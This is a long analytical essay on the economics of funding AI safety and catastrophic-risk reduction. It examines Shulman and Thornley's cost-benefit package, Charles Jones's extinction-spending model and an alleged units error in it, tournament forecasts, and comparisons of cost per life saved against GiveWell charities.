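Shulman and Thornley chose most of the other inputs to make the test hard. The $7 million is the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation gave for 2021, and 7% is the highest of the usual discount rates. They also assume all the costs come at the start and all the benefits at the end. They think a 0.5-point cut is a better estimate, and changing that input alone raises the ratio to about 8. Also using the department's main 2021 figure of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate brings the benefits to $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

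That last ratio is too high to take literally. A 0.5-point cut in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.28 points, and the VSL becomes unreliable for cuts much smaller than that. At $11.8 million per life, a household of four would have to value the cut at about $131,000 before discounting. In Hammitt's example, a buyer facing a combined cut of about that size would pay at most half of what simple multiplication gives, so the ratio may be nearer 10 than 20, and possibly lower. The package would probably still pass a cost-benefit test, because the household's share of the cost is only about $4,850. Even a family willing to spend only a fifth of its $60,000 annual budget, once, would pay more than twice that.

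Shulman and Thornley also value the 0.1-point cut in life-years instead of lives. At $100,000 for each year of healthy life, the cut is worth $412 billion, barely more than the $400 billion cost. Americans already alive would receive 80% of that benefit, about $330 billion, which exceeds the unrounded cost of $319.6 billion but not the $400 billion figure. At $50,000 a year, which American health researchers often cite, the package would have to cut the risk by about 0.2 points for its benefits to exceed its cost. The conclusion therefore depends on the size of the cut, which is the input with the least evidence behind it.

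### The AI part of the package

Shulman and Thornley estimate that the package would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They support this figure with a thought experiment about possible worlds, and say they don't have room for a full defence. Imagining a thousand worlds helps a reader grasp how small the claimed reduction is, but it isn't evidence that the package would prevent a catastrophe in one of them. Shulman and Thornley also don't say how much of the reduction would come from AI safety.

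The biological measures, which make up most of the package's cost, have a second justification that doesn't apply to alignment research. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of a pandemic that bad by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the biological measures cost. Such pandemics have come about once a century, so that would cut the risk by about a fifth. No AI disaster has been anywhere near as large, so nobody can estimate the frequency of such disasters from past cases.

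An assessor can still test the AI item alone by asking how much it would have to achieve. If 0.1 points is worth $646 billion, then $10 billion breaks even at a cut of about 0.0015 points. Other assumptions change that figure by a factor of about four:

| Assumptions | Cut needed to justify $10 billion | As a probability |
|---|---|---|
| $7 million VSL, 7% discount rate | 0.0015 points | 1 in 65,000 |
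| The same, counting only Americans already alive | 0.0019 points | 1 in 52,000 |
| $100,000 per healthy life-year, 7% discount rate | 0.0024 points | 1 in 41,000 |
| $11.8 million VSL, 3% discount rate | 0.0006 points | 1 in 160,000 |

Spread evenly over a century, Ord's 10% risk from AI is about 1.05% a decade. On the first row's assumptions, the AI item would need to remove only about 1/700 of that risk to justify its cost. Shulman and Thornley put world spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at under $100 million a year, so their proposal would multiply it by at least ten. Someone who accepts Ord's figure but rejects the item has to believe that a decade of such funding would remove less than 1/700 of the risk, or that it would do about as much harm as good. Someone who thinks the risk is a thousand times smaller can easily reject the item, because the required reduction would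 be larger than the whole risk.

If the $10 billion as a whole passed a cost-benefit test, that would not show that each grant within it passes, partly because projects can overlap. Shulman and Thornley give a made-up example. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen gets loose and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research halves the first chance and better monitoring halves the second. Either one alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would cut it by only another quarter of a point. Two alignment programmes that guard against the same failure would overlap even more.

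### Ord's objections

Ord commented on a draft of the paper. He was sympathetic to the idea that concern for people already alive could justify substantial spending, but he didn't think the argument quite established this.

Ord's first objection was that the calculation fails outside the United States. Britain has about a fifth of the population and uses a VSL about a fifth as large, so the benefits to Britain would be 25 times smaller. If Britain had to pay for the whole package, the ratio of 1.6 would fall to about 0.06, and even a ratio of 20 would fall to 0.8. Thornley replied that countries could share the cost. The published paper gives the example of a $1 trillion project that cuts the risk by 0.1 points, which is too expensive for America alone but worthwhile for a coalition. Ord answered that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach, and that relying on them weakens the case.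 Thornley's counterexample was the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the treaty succeeded partly because cutting those chemicals was in America's interest even if it acted alone.

Thornley's example fits the AI spending better than the whole package. America alone could justify spending $10 billion on AI safety if the money cut the risk by 0.0015 percentage points, and other countries would benefit whether or not they paid. Britain would need a cut of about 0.04 percentage points to justify the same spending, though it could fund a smaller programme.

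Ord also pointed out that cost-benefit analysis is supposed to test each extra piece of spending, and a package can pass on average even when some pieces fail. If the whole package only just passes, some of it probably fails, and a government following the method would spend well under $400 billion. Thornley replied that the package only just passes because the calculation's assumptions are so conservative, and that each measure could plausibly pass under more reasonable ones. He wrote a new paragraph with less conservative ratios in response.

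The case for alignment research might look stronger if the package's items were assessed separately. By Ord's estimates, AI accounts for more than half of the combined risk, but it would get about 3% of the money. AI spending should therefore be among the better-value items, unless AI risk is much harder to reduce than the others. It could well be, because nobody yet knows how to align a very capable AI system, whereas engineers already know how to build a pathogen detector.

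His remaining worry was that officials dislike basing large decisions on educated guesses. Thornley agreed that this was a major problem, but suggested that an unbiased speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. That isn't quite right, because an estimate can be correct on average and still be too high more often than too low. If a programme has a 10% chance of cutting the risk by 0.01 points and otherwise does nothing, the unbiased estimate is 0.001 points, which is too high nine times out of ten. This is no reason to reject the programme, but officials who fund many such programmes should expect most of them to have no effect.

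The estimates are also probably biased. People who think a risk is large and reducible are more likely to spend years studying it and to publish proposals. Shulman advised Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research. The 0.1-point figure could still be right, but an official would want estimates from people with less of a stake in the answer.

### Using forecasts from a tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which more than 200 people spent four months estimating the chances of catastrophes. Some were experts on the risks, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually good records on ordinary forecasting questions. The superforecasters thought AI was much less dangerous than the experts did.

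*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies Shulman and Thornley's method to the superforecasters' figures, using a $7 million value of a statistical life and a 3% discount rate. It estimates how much reducing each risk by 1% is worth to the United States. The reduction is relative, so a 0.73% risk falls by only 0.0073 percentage points. The author had not checked the workings, but the main AI figure is easy to reproduce. A 0.73% chance of losing a tenth of about 375 million Americans means about 274,000 expected deaths. Preventing 1% of those deaths, valued at $7 million each and discounted for 28 years, is worth $8.4 billion.

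The experts' values below come from scaling the published ones in proportion to the risk:

| AI risk by 2050 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 0.73% | 5% |
| Value to the US of removing 1% of that risk | $8.4 billion | $58 billion |
| Chance of extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Value to the US of removing 1% of that risk | $3.4 billion | $125 billion |

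The first pair of values is a lower limit because it is calculated as if every catastrophe killed exactly 10% of people. The experts' extinction figure can be larger than their catastrophe figure for the same reason. Adding the two figures would count extinction twice, since it is also a catastrophe.

Using the superforecasters' estimates, spending $10 billion on AI safety breaks even if it removes about 1.2% of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050. Using the experts' estimates, it would need to remove less than 0.2%. People could reasonably dispute whether the spending would achieve either reduction, but neither case depends on a tiny probability of an astronomical payoff. Breaking even by 2030 is much harder. The superforecasters gave only a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by then, so $10 billion would have to remove about half of the risk. They made these forecasts before most of the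 recent progress in AI, so their low near-term estimates deserve less weight now.

The estimate for all causes of extinction needs more caution. It values a 1% cut in total extinction risk by 2050 at about $35 billion, using a total risk of 0.3%. But the superforecasters' separate figures for AI, nuclear war and natural disasters add up to only about 0.04%. Biological risk can't explain the difference, since they put it at 0.012% for the whole period to 2100. The organisers asked about total risk in a separate question, and the answers are inconsistent. The AI figures are a better basis for assessing alignment research.

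These values also include some people who don't exist yet. The author suggests the 2050 horizon partly for readers who care only about people alive today, but the calculation uses the projected 2050 population. Perhaps a quarter of the Americans alive then will have been born after the tournament. Excluding them would reduce the $8.4 billion to a little over $6 billion and raise the break-even cut from 1.2% of the risk to about 1.6%.

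### A minister's version of the argument

In May 2026, Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, said in the Giblin Lecture at the University of Tasmania that standard valuation methods support large spending to prevent extinction, even with no weight given to people not yet born. The Australian Treasury published the lecture as *The economics of human extinction* (2026).

Leigh does not himself calculate the benefits to living people alone. His formula for social welfare adds up well-being for as long as humanity survives, so it includes future generations. For the claim about living people, he relies mainly on an economic model by Charles Jones, which produces large spending figures even without counting future generations. He also cites Millett and Snyder-Beattie, whose case for preventing extinction, he says, remains substantial even after steep discounting of future benefits.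 But most of their estimates no longer pass a cost-benefit test when future lives are left out entirely rather than discounted.

The lecture is more useful on why governments might ignore a favourable result. A country that pays for safety gets only part of the benefit, so Leigh expects each government to wait for others to pay. A politician who prevents a disaster also has nothing to show voters. Leigh thinks a country of Australia's size would have more influence by becoming very good at something narrow, such as evaluating AI systems, and he doesn't propose that it fund a package like the American one. This fits Ord's point about Britain, because a small country can more easily justify a modest programme that other countries will use than an entire plan to protect the world.

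## An economic model of spending against AI extinction risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), Charles Jones, the Stanford economist whose model Leigh cited, asks what share of national income people should give up to make extinction by AI less likely. Shulman and Thornley start instead from a list of measures. Jones's main results give future generations no weight. Under his central assumptions, people should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, and he concludes that at least 1% a year is justified in most of the cases he tries. These figures are far larger than the cost of Shulman and Thornley's package, but they appear to depend on comparing the benefits of ten years' spending with the cost of only one year's.

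### The Covid-19 comparison

Jones writes that he first thought the question was too open-ended for standard economics, but the pandemic changed his mind. Covid-19 killed 1.3 million Americans, and he puts its mortality rate at around 0.3%. People cut back their activity so much that the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as high as 0.3%, so Jones suggests that a comparable sacrifice could be worthwhile. In an earlier, similar model of the pandemic, he and two other economists estimated that Americans would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid a disease that killed 0.44% of them.

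Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount to lose. Losing 4% of GDP every year for a decade would cost about ten times as much as losing it once. The deaths also happened despite distancing, so the 0.3% doesn't measure how much risk the lost output removed. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, adds that Covid clearly killed people and the cost of fighting it was well defined, whereas it is less clear what an investment against AI risk would consist of.

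### Consumption against safety

In the model, a typical person divides an income y between consumption c and spending on safety x. There is one danger of extinction, at the end of a period that lasts ten years in the baseline. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending x, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it because it comes later. Spending is at its best level when one more dollar of safety is worth exactly as much as the dollar of consumption it replaces. Jones rearranges that condition into a rule:

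s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

The share of income spent on safety is s. Effectiveness is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is a multiple of yearly consumption per person, about 180 if a life is valued at $10 million and yearly consumption is $56,000.

Because the three factors multiply, a high value of life can't make up for spending that achieves nothing. Jones illustrates the rule with values that don't come from data on safety spending. An effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1% give 1.8% of GDP, as do the effectiveness of 0.1 and risk of 0.1% in Jones's slides from July 2025.

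For his main results he needs to know how the risk falls as spending grows, and he assumes

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it, and α determines how quickly this removable risk falls as spending rises. Jones chooses α based on ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on safety.

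| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove (φ) | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Part of that share removed by one year's GDP (ξ) | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Years until the danger (T) | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |

In the baseline, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. For the United States, that means spending about $30 trillion to reduce the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. This assumption is pessimistic about what money can do, and it is also a guess. Jones ends his July slides by asking what evidence there is on how effective such spending is.

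Unlike multiplying by a VSL, the model accounts for people becoming less willing to pay as they get poorer. Someone who has given up 15.8% of their consumption values the next dollar about 40% more than before.

### The published results

At the baseline, spending 15.8% of GDP a year leaves a risk of 0.67%, having removed two-thirds of what money could remove. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

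| Case | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| $5 million a life | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Danger in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
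| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations, drawing each input at random from its range. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of runs, zero in 33.1%, and somewhere in between in under 2%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the share of runs in which the best level was zero fell to 12.8%.

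The 65.1% depends on the ranges that Jones chose, so it is not the probability that large spending is wise. For instance, Jones draws the share of the risk that spending can remove uniformly between 0 and 100%, which assumes that spending can remove half the risk on average.

### When the best spending is zero

The first dollar removes more risk than any later one, so if the first isn't worth spending, none is. Jones's approximate condition for spending nothing is

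ξ × T × WTP < 1

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the value, in years of income, of removing all the removable risk. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have 30 left when the danger comes, so Jones reduces the $10 million to $7.5 million. After discounting, that is roughly 120 years of consumption. Half of a 1% risk is 0.5%, and 0.5% of 120 years gives a WTP of 0.6 years of income. The left side of the condition is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If the risk, the removable share or the effectiveness were one-fifth as large, the left side would be 0.6 and the best spending would be zero.

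Suppose speculative research as a whole has a one in ten chance of finding a method that could remove all of the risk. Spending can then remove 10% of the risk in expectation, one-fifth of the share assumed in the baseline. With the model's other assumptions unchanged, society should spend nothing on this research.

But a project with a low chance of success can still be effective if it is cheap enough, because the model measures effectiveness by the risk removed per dollar. A project with a 1% chance of success is better value than one with a 50% chance if it costs a hundredth as much and its success would do as much good. The long shot in the example is not cost-effective because it is unlikely to succeed and is as expensive as everything else in the baseline.

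### Checking the baseline

Simple arithmetic shows a problem with the 15.8% figure. Spending at that rate for ten years costs 1.58 years of consumption, or about $88,500 a person, and lowers the risk of extinction by 0.33 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $33,000 a person, or about $23,000 after the model's adjustments for age and delay. Jones estimates that removing *all* the removable risk would be worth 60% of a year's income, yet his best plan costs 158% of a year's income and removes two-thirds of that risk.

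The likely cause is a mismatch of units. Each period in the model lasts ten years and has an income of 1, so a footnote correctly treats one year's GDP as a tenth of a period's income. Spending 15.8% of income throughout the period therefore reduces the risk by as much as spending 1.58 years of GDP should. But Jones enters the value of life as 180 years of consumption, and the equation compares it with the period's income as if the period lasted one year. The calculation thus includes the risk reduction from ten years of spending but only one year's worth of the consumption given up to pay for it.

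Dividing the value of life by ten puts both sides in the same units. T then drops out of the condition for spending nothing, which becomes ξ × WTP < 1. At the baseline, the left side is 0.3 instead of 3, so the best amount to spend is zero. In the exact version of the equation, the first dollar buys about 42 cents' worth of safety.

The same correction reduces the best level of spending to zero in every case in the table that counts only living people. The case closest to justifying spending is the one in which spending a year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk, where the first dollar buys 98 cents' worth of safety. Only the case that includes a future generation still justifies spending, at a few percent of GDP a year. This is a problem for a paper meant to show that spending is justified without counting future generations. With Jones's ranges for the inputs, the share of simulations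 with zero spending would rise from 33.1% to about 84%. If the risk could be as high as 10%, the share would rise from 12.8% to about half.

In his introduction, Jones values avoiding a 1% risk at $100,000 a person and spreads that sum over two decades, which comes to about 5% of GDP a year. That figure assumes the spending removes the whole risk, and he notes that it still needs to be adjusted for effectiveness. The problem arises in how the model makes that adjustment.

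#### What survives the correction

None of this shows that large spending would be a mistake, because the corrected model gives high figures again when the risk is higher. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged:

| Risk of extinction with no spending | Best spending as published | Best spending in consistent units |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP a year | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | not given | 8.3% |
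| 10% | not given | 15.8% |

Any spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. A reader who accepts those numbers for the coming decade would reach Jones's conclusion, but the survey questions were not specifically about that period. Lashkari also warns that the wording may have influenced the answers, and quotes critics who say the survey was designed from the perspective of people already worried about extinction. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, even the experts' estimate for 2050 was 1.1%, which is below the threshold.

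The case for spending at least 1% of GDP a year would also hold if the spending were more effective. Jones assumes that it would take a full year's GDP to remove half of the removable risk. If it took a tenth of that, the best level of spending at a 1% risk would be about 2% of GDP a year. His claim that at least 1% is justified may therefore be true, but his baseline does not support it.

#### What Jones and his discussants say about it

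Jones has not corrected or explained the mismatch in his drafts or slides. His January 2025 draft has the same footnote and the same 15.8% as the March version, and he presented the same calibration that August. The paper is now a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2026), and in its abstract Jones again says that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios. He repeated the 8% average in an interview with Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026). *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), by other researchers, cites the 1% figure without commenting on the units.

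One of Lashkari's slides applies the simple rule in dollars, multiplying an effectiveness of 0.01 by $100,000 to get $1,000 a person. Below that is the baseline result, 16% of $86,000, or nearly $14,000. He marked the first calculation with two question marks, apparently because he doubted the effectiveness figure. He did not point out that the $1,000 is a total for the whole period, while the $14,000 is per year.

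The economist Judith Chevalier accepts Jones's main conclusion but questions whether any government would act on it. In *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), she compares AI with asteroids, which can also threaten everyone at once. She estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion to reduce the ten-year chance of an asteroid devastating the country by 1.2 in 100,000. That is around $0.75 million for each expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses. She suggests that people may mind extinction less than the sum of the individual deaths, or may find small probabilities hard to judge.

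If the second explanation is right, low spending on asteroids is weak evidence of what safety is worth. Her figure is still useful as a forecast of what governments will pay. Like Leigh, she expects countries to wait for others to pay. She also notes that Congress and the president kept asteroid spending in the 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk.

### What the model implies for a small programme

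Jones's results concern spending on the scale of the whole economy, and 1% of American GDP alone is about $310 billion a year. By May 2026, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he was suggesting more modestly that $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, is easy to justify. If a life is valued at $10 million, that spending is worthwhile only if it cuts Americans' risk of extinction by at least about 1 in 34,000. On his baseline assumptions it would cut the risk by only about 1 in 90,000, so it is justified only if the risk is well above 1% or the money reduces it by more than he assumes.

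The model could understate the return per dollar on a programme costing millions or a few billion, because ξ describes what $30 trillion would achieve. Anyone spending that much would fund the good ideas early and then a great many poor ones. The exponential curve allows for only a little of this decline. In the baseline, the first dollar removes only about 40% more risk than the average dollar in the first year's GDP. In a field with a few hundred researchers, the best unfunded project could easily be many times better than the average use of $30 trillion.

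At the baseline's starting rate, $1 billion cuts the risk by about 1 in 9 million, but it would need to cut it by 1 in 4.8 million to meet the government's break-even bar. A $1 billion programme would therefore have to be only about twice as effective per dollar as Jones assumes for the first dollar of economy-wide spending. The corrected model gives a poor return on spending 15% of GDP, but a funder with a promising project could still have good reason to pay for it.

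However, reducing the risk may depend more on slowing AI development than on research. Lashkari asks whether spending on safety can be separated from the pace of AI development, since many proposals for reducing the risk would also slow AI down. The economist Joshua Gans, who attended the conference where Jones presented the paper, says in *i think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk is to dramatically curtail the rate of AI improvement. If he is right, the main sacrifice for safety is the benefit people lose by getting advanced AI later, and a grant to a few theorists would remove very little risk.

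The more recent *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among improving its models, making them safer and serving customers. In one scenario with a 25% chance of catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research lowers that chance to 14%, but customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received while the company was developing its most advanced systems. Gan states that these figures follow from assumed risks, and the effect of safety research on the danger is also an assumption.

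A funder considering a $10 million alignment project can still multiply effectiveness, risk and the value of life, as Jones does. But she would have to replace his effectiveness figure with an estimate of what that project's researchers are likely to achieve.

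## Comparisons with the best global health charities

A donor who has already decided to give away $10 million faces a different choice from the people in Jones's model, who weigh safety against everything else they could buy. She wants to save as many lives as she can, so alignment research would have to save more lives than the same money spent on malaria nets.

A project can pass the US government's test and still save far fewer lives per dollar than the best global health charities. If Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package cut the risk of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it would save about five million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. GiveWell's charities save a life for about $5,000. Even with the 0.5-point cut that Shulman and Thornley think more likely, the package would cost $16,000 per life. The package's $10 billion for AI safety would pass the government's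 test if it cut the risk by 0.0015 points, but it would need to cut the risk by 0.04 points to match the charities.

After Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, recommended Jones's paper to an online forum, one reader raised the same problem, objecting that GiveWell's charities save a life for about 1/2,000 of the $10 million Jones uses. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, and replied that Jones was writing for policymakers. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* extends Jones's model to people who also care about strangers. Under the extended model, someone altruistic enough should fund whatever saves lives most cheaply.

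### Two estimates that count only living people

The best-known attempts to apply that rule come from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, priced a reduction in extinction risk from all causes. Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, priced several kinds of work, including AI safety. Their arithmetic is short enough to set side by side:

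| Step | Lewis | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Risk this century | 1%, all causes | 10%, AI only |
| Spending that removes 1% of that risk | $1 billion a year for 100 years | $100 million a year for 30 years |
| Total cost | $100 billion | $3 billion |
| Fall in the risk | 0.01 points | 0.1 points |
| People alive | 7.6 billion | 8 billion |
| Expected lives saved | 760,000 | 8 million |
| Cost per life | $132,000 | $375 |

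The answers differ by a factor of about 350, entirely because of empirical estimates rather than moral assumptions. Lifland's estimate of the risk is ten times higher, and his estimate of the cost of removing 1% of that risk is 33 times lower.

Neither cost estimate comes from a study of alignment research. Lewis adapted his from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's work on engineered pandemics. Lifland used an old estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that an extra $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1%. He wasn't sure whether this meant 1% of the risk or one percentage point, and he had to guess how many years of spending it would take. His cost per life falls to $37.50 if it meant one percentage point, and rises to $1,250 if the spending had to continue for a century.

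Lifland's estimates for biological risk show how much these comparisons depend on judgement. Using Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure of $250 billion for a 1% cut in biological risk, he calculated a cost of $104,000 per life saved. He then lowered his estimate to $1,000 because they call their figure conservative and the same work would also prevent smaller pandemics. If a 1% cut in AI risk also cost $250 billion, AI safety would save lives at about $31,000 each, six times the charity bar.

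Lewis gives his own result per year of life. The average person in 2018 had about 32.5 years left, so everyone alive had 247 billion years left in total. Spending $1 billion in one year lowers that year's risk from 100 in a million to 99 in a million, which saves about 247,000 life-years at $4,000 each. Lewis's model used ranges rather than single numbers, and it gave about 330,000 life-years, or $3,000 each, and a mean cost per life-year of $9,200.

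The mean is higher because averaging costs gives great weight to the cases in which the money achieves little. Suppose $100 is equally likely to buy ten life-years or one. The cost per life-year is either $10 or $100, which averages $55. But $100 buys 5.5 life-years in expectation, at about $18 each. A donor who wants to save the most life-years in expectation should therefore use Lewis's $3,000 figure instead of his $9,200.

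Both figures are far above the charities' cost per life-year. If a child saved from malaria lives another 60 years, $5,000 per life is about $83 per life-year. Lewis's work costs 36 times as much on the lower figure and 110 times as much on the higher one. He still calls it a good buy because it compares well with extra spending on health care in rich countries.

Lifland's estimate, by contrast, made AI safety look 12 times as cost-effective as bed nets, based on GiveWell's figure at the time of $4,500 per life saved. He still described the two as roughly equal, because his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. He concluded that strongly prioritizing AI risk may require caring about future people. Without that, the case depends on debatable claims about how much the work achieves and how much animals matter, since he estimated that animal welfare work does the equivalent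 of saving a human life for $450.

Lifland was right not to take the twelvefold lead at face value. Suppose a donor starts out expecting AI safety to be about as cost-effective as nets, give or take a factor of ten. If Lifland's estimate is also uncertain by a factor of ten, she should give it the same weight as her starting expectation and conclude that AI safety is about 3.5 times better. If the estimate is uncertain by a factor of 100, the lead shrinks to about 1.6 times. A lead that small may still be a reason to donate, but it could disappear with one more pessimistic assumption. For example, Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, responded to Lifland's post that he thought AI risk was substantially harder to reduce than 80,000 Hours had assumed, given the projects actually available to fund.

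### Whether longtermism changes what donors do

Lifland was partly answering Alexander, who argues in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* that longtermists and thoughtful people who care only about the present rarely disagree in practice. Alexander could think of a few exceptions, such as that a longtermist might pay to raise economic growth by 0.01% a year, because the gain compounds over centuries, or try to improve society's values gradually. But he seldom saw longtermists do either, because most of them expect AI to transform the world within a century.

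Alexander had to invent a choice on which longtermists and people who count only the present would clearly disagree. One option lifts a billion people out of poverty for certain, and the other removes a 1% chance of a nuclear war that kills ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the present, while a longtermist strongly prefers to prevent the war. Alexander points out that nobody is offered such a choice. In his more realistic example, spending $30 million for a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse does only as well as the charities, and he expected real projects to do much better.

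Lifland wasn't convinced, because Alexander's break-even price of $30 million for a one-in-a-million reduction in risk is equivalent to $3 billion for a reduction of 0.01 percentage points. A proposed longtermist fund aimed to achieve a 0.01-point reduction for between $100 million and $1 billion. The break-even price is only three times the top of that range, so a modest error in the fund's estimates could leave its projects no more cost-effective than malaria nets.

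Lifland also rejected the idea that such small probabilities can be ignored because nobody can calculate them. A day of work by an average AI safety researcher presumably changes the risk by less than one in a million, but funders still have to decide whether to pay for it.

The fund's range is weak evidence because it describes what the fund would be willing to pay. A commenter on Lifland's post pointed out that proposing to save lives for $500 each doesn't show that anyone can do it. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* (Grilo 2024) collects several such thresholds. The median is a reduction in existential risk of 2.17 × 10^-13 per dollar, or about $580 per expected life saved, counting only people now alive and assuming the catastrophe would kill everyone. Grilo adds that, as far as he knows, people always guess these reductions directly.

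Alexander replied to Lifland by asking whether donors might already have used up the cheap opportunities, since longtermist funds were reporting trouble finding projects. He also said that his concern rests on an intuition that human extinction would be worse than the deaths of many billions of people. This weakens his original argument, because someone with that intuition has a reason to fund AI safety that a person who counts only living people does not share. If the comparison with malaria nets is close, that extra reason could decide it.

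MacAskill, replying to Alexander's essay, thought that any agreement between the two groups was fragile. New evidence or more money for reducing existential risk could end it. If AI progress slowed and the danger receded, people who had joined for the sake of their own generation might leave. Others might decide that advanced AI would benefit them enough to justify the risk, and try to speed up its development.

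#### The suspicion of a convenient answer

Lewis and Lifland both distrust the conclusion that AI safety is the best choice whether or not future people count. Longtermists chose to work on extinction because it threatens the whole future, so it would be a striking coincidence if the same work were also the cheapest way to save people alive today. People who have committed their careers to a cause also have a motive to believe that every moral view supports it.

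Extinction would kill everyone alive, so work to prevent it was always likely to be valuable to the present generation. One commenter on Lifland's post added that global health donors look for interventions backed by strong evidence, which rules out many others. Donors willing to accept weak evidence have more options, and may find one that saves more lives now.

The suspicion is therefore a reason to check the estimates, but it can't show whether they are too high or too low. It applies more strongly to the claim that AI safety is the *best* use of money than to the claim that it is a good one. Lewis claims only that it is a good one, and thinks this matters to anyone unsure how much future people count. A donor needs less confidence in longtermism to choose the work if it is good value for living people, even if it isn't the best.

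### Diminishing returns

AI safety may become less cost-effective than malaria nets as donors spend more, even if it was once more cost-effective. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made this objection in the comments on Lifland's post. He guessed that the first $1 billion spent on reducing existential risk would be very cost-effective, but expected total spending to reach tens or hundreds of billions over the next few decades. A new donation adds to the end of that total, where he thought returns were probably 10 to 100 times lower than on the first billion. Someone who counts only living people could then reasonably prefer to fund nets.

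Lifland thought this was plausible but not obvious for AI. In a field without an agreed approach, there may be no easy discoveries for the first researchers to make, and their work may help later researchers achieve more. Another comment in the exchange suggested that returns are logarithmic, perhaps after increasing returns on the first $100 million.

With logarithmic returns, every doubling of spending removes the same amount of risk, so going from $1 billion to $2 billion does as much good as going from $10 billion to $20 billion. An extra dollar therefore does a tenth as much good at $10 billion as at $1 billion, and a hundredth as much at $100 billion, which supports Todd's objection. *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, by Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, found that more money for AI safety was justified even for the present generation.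 But according to a comment on Lifland's post, the logarithmic analyses in this line of work covered only about the first $3 billion of AI safety spending.

Estimates of how far returns have already fallen depend on which spending counts as AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites an estimate of $50 million for work on catastrophic AI risks in 2020. Impatient_Longtermist gives just over $100 million worldwide in 2024, while *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* gives $1 billion to $2 billion a year for the United States alone. The higher figure probably includes much more of what companies spend on making their products work as intended.

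A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose Lifland's $375 was correct when the field spent about $100 million a year, and the cost per life has since risen in proportion to the annual budget:

| Annual spending on AI safety | Cost per living person saved |
|---|---|
| $100 million | $375 |
| $300 million | $1,125 |
| $1 billion | $3,750 |
| $1.3 billion | about $5,000 |
| $2 billion | $7,500 |

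AI safety stops being more cost-effective than the charities when spending reaches about $1.3 billion a year, which is within the range for American spending. If only work aimed at catastrophic risks counts, the budget is probably a few hundred million dollars, and AI safety is perhaps four times as cost-effective as the charities.

Higher estimates of the risk, by contrast, lower the cost per life saved. If the risk is 25% instead of Lifland's 10%, and removing 1% of it costs the same, every figure in the table falls by 60% and the break-even budget rises to about $3.3 billion. Even Lewis's figure would fall from $132,000 to about $5,300 per life, close to the charity bar. If the risk is 1%, the break-even budget is only $130 million.

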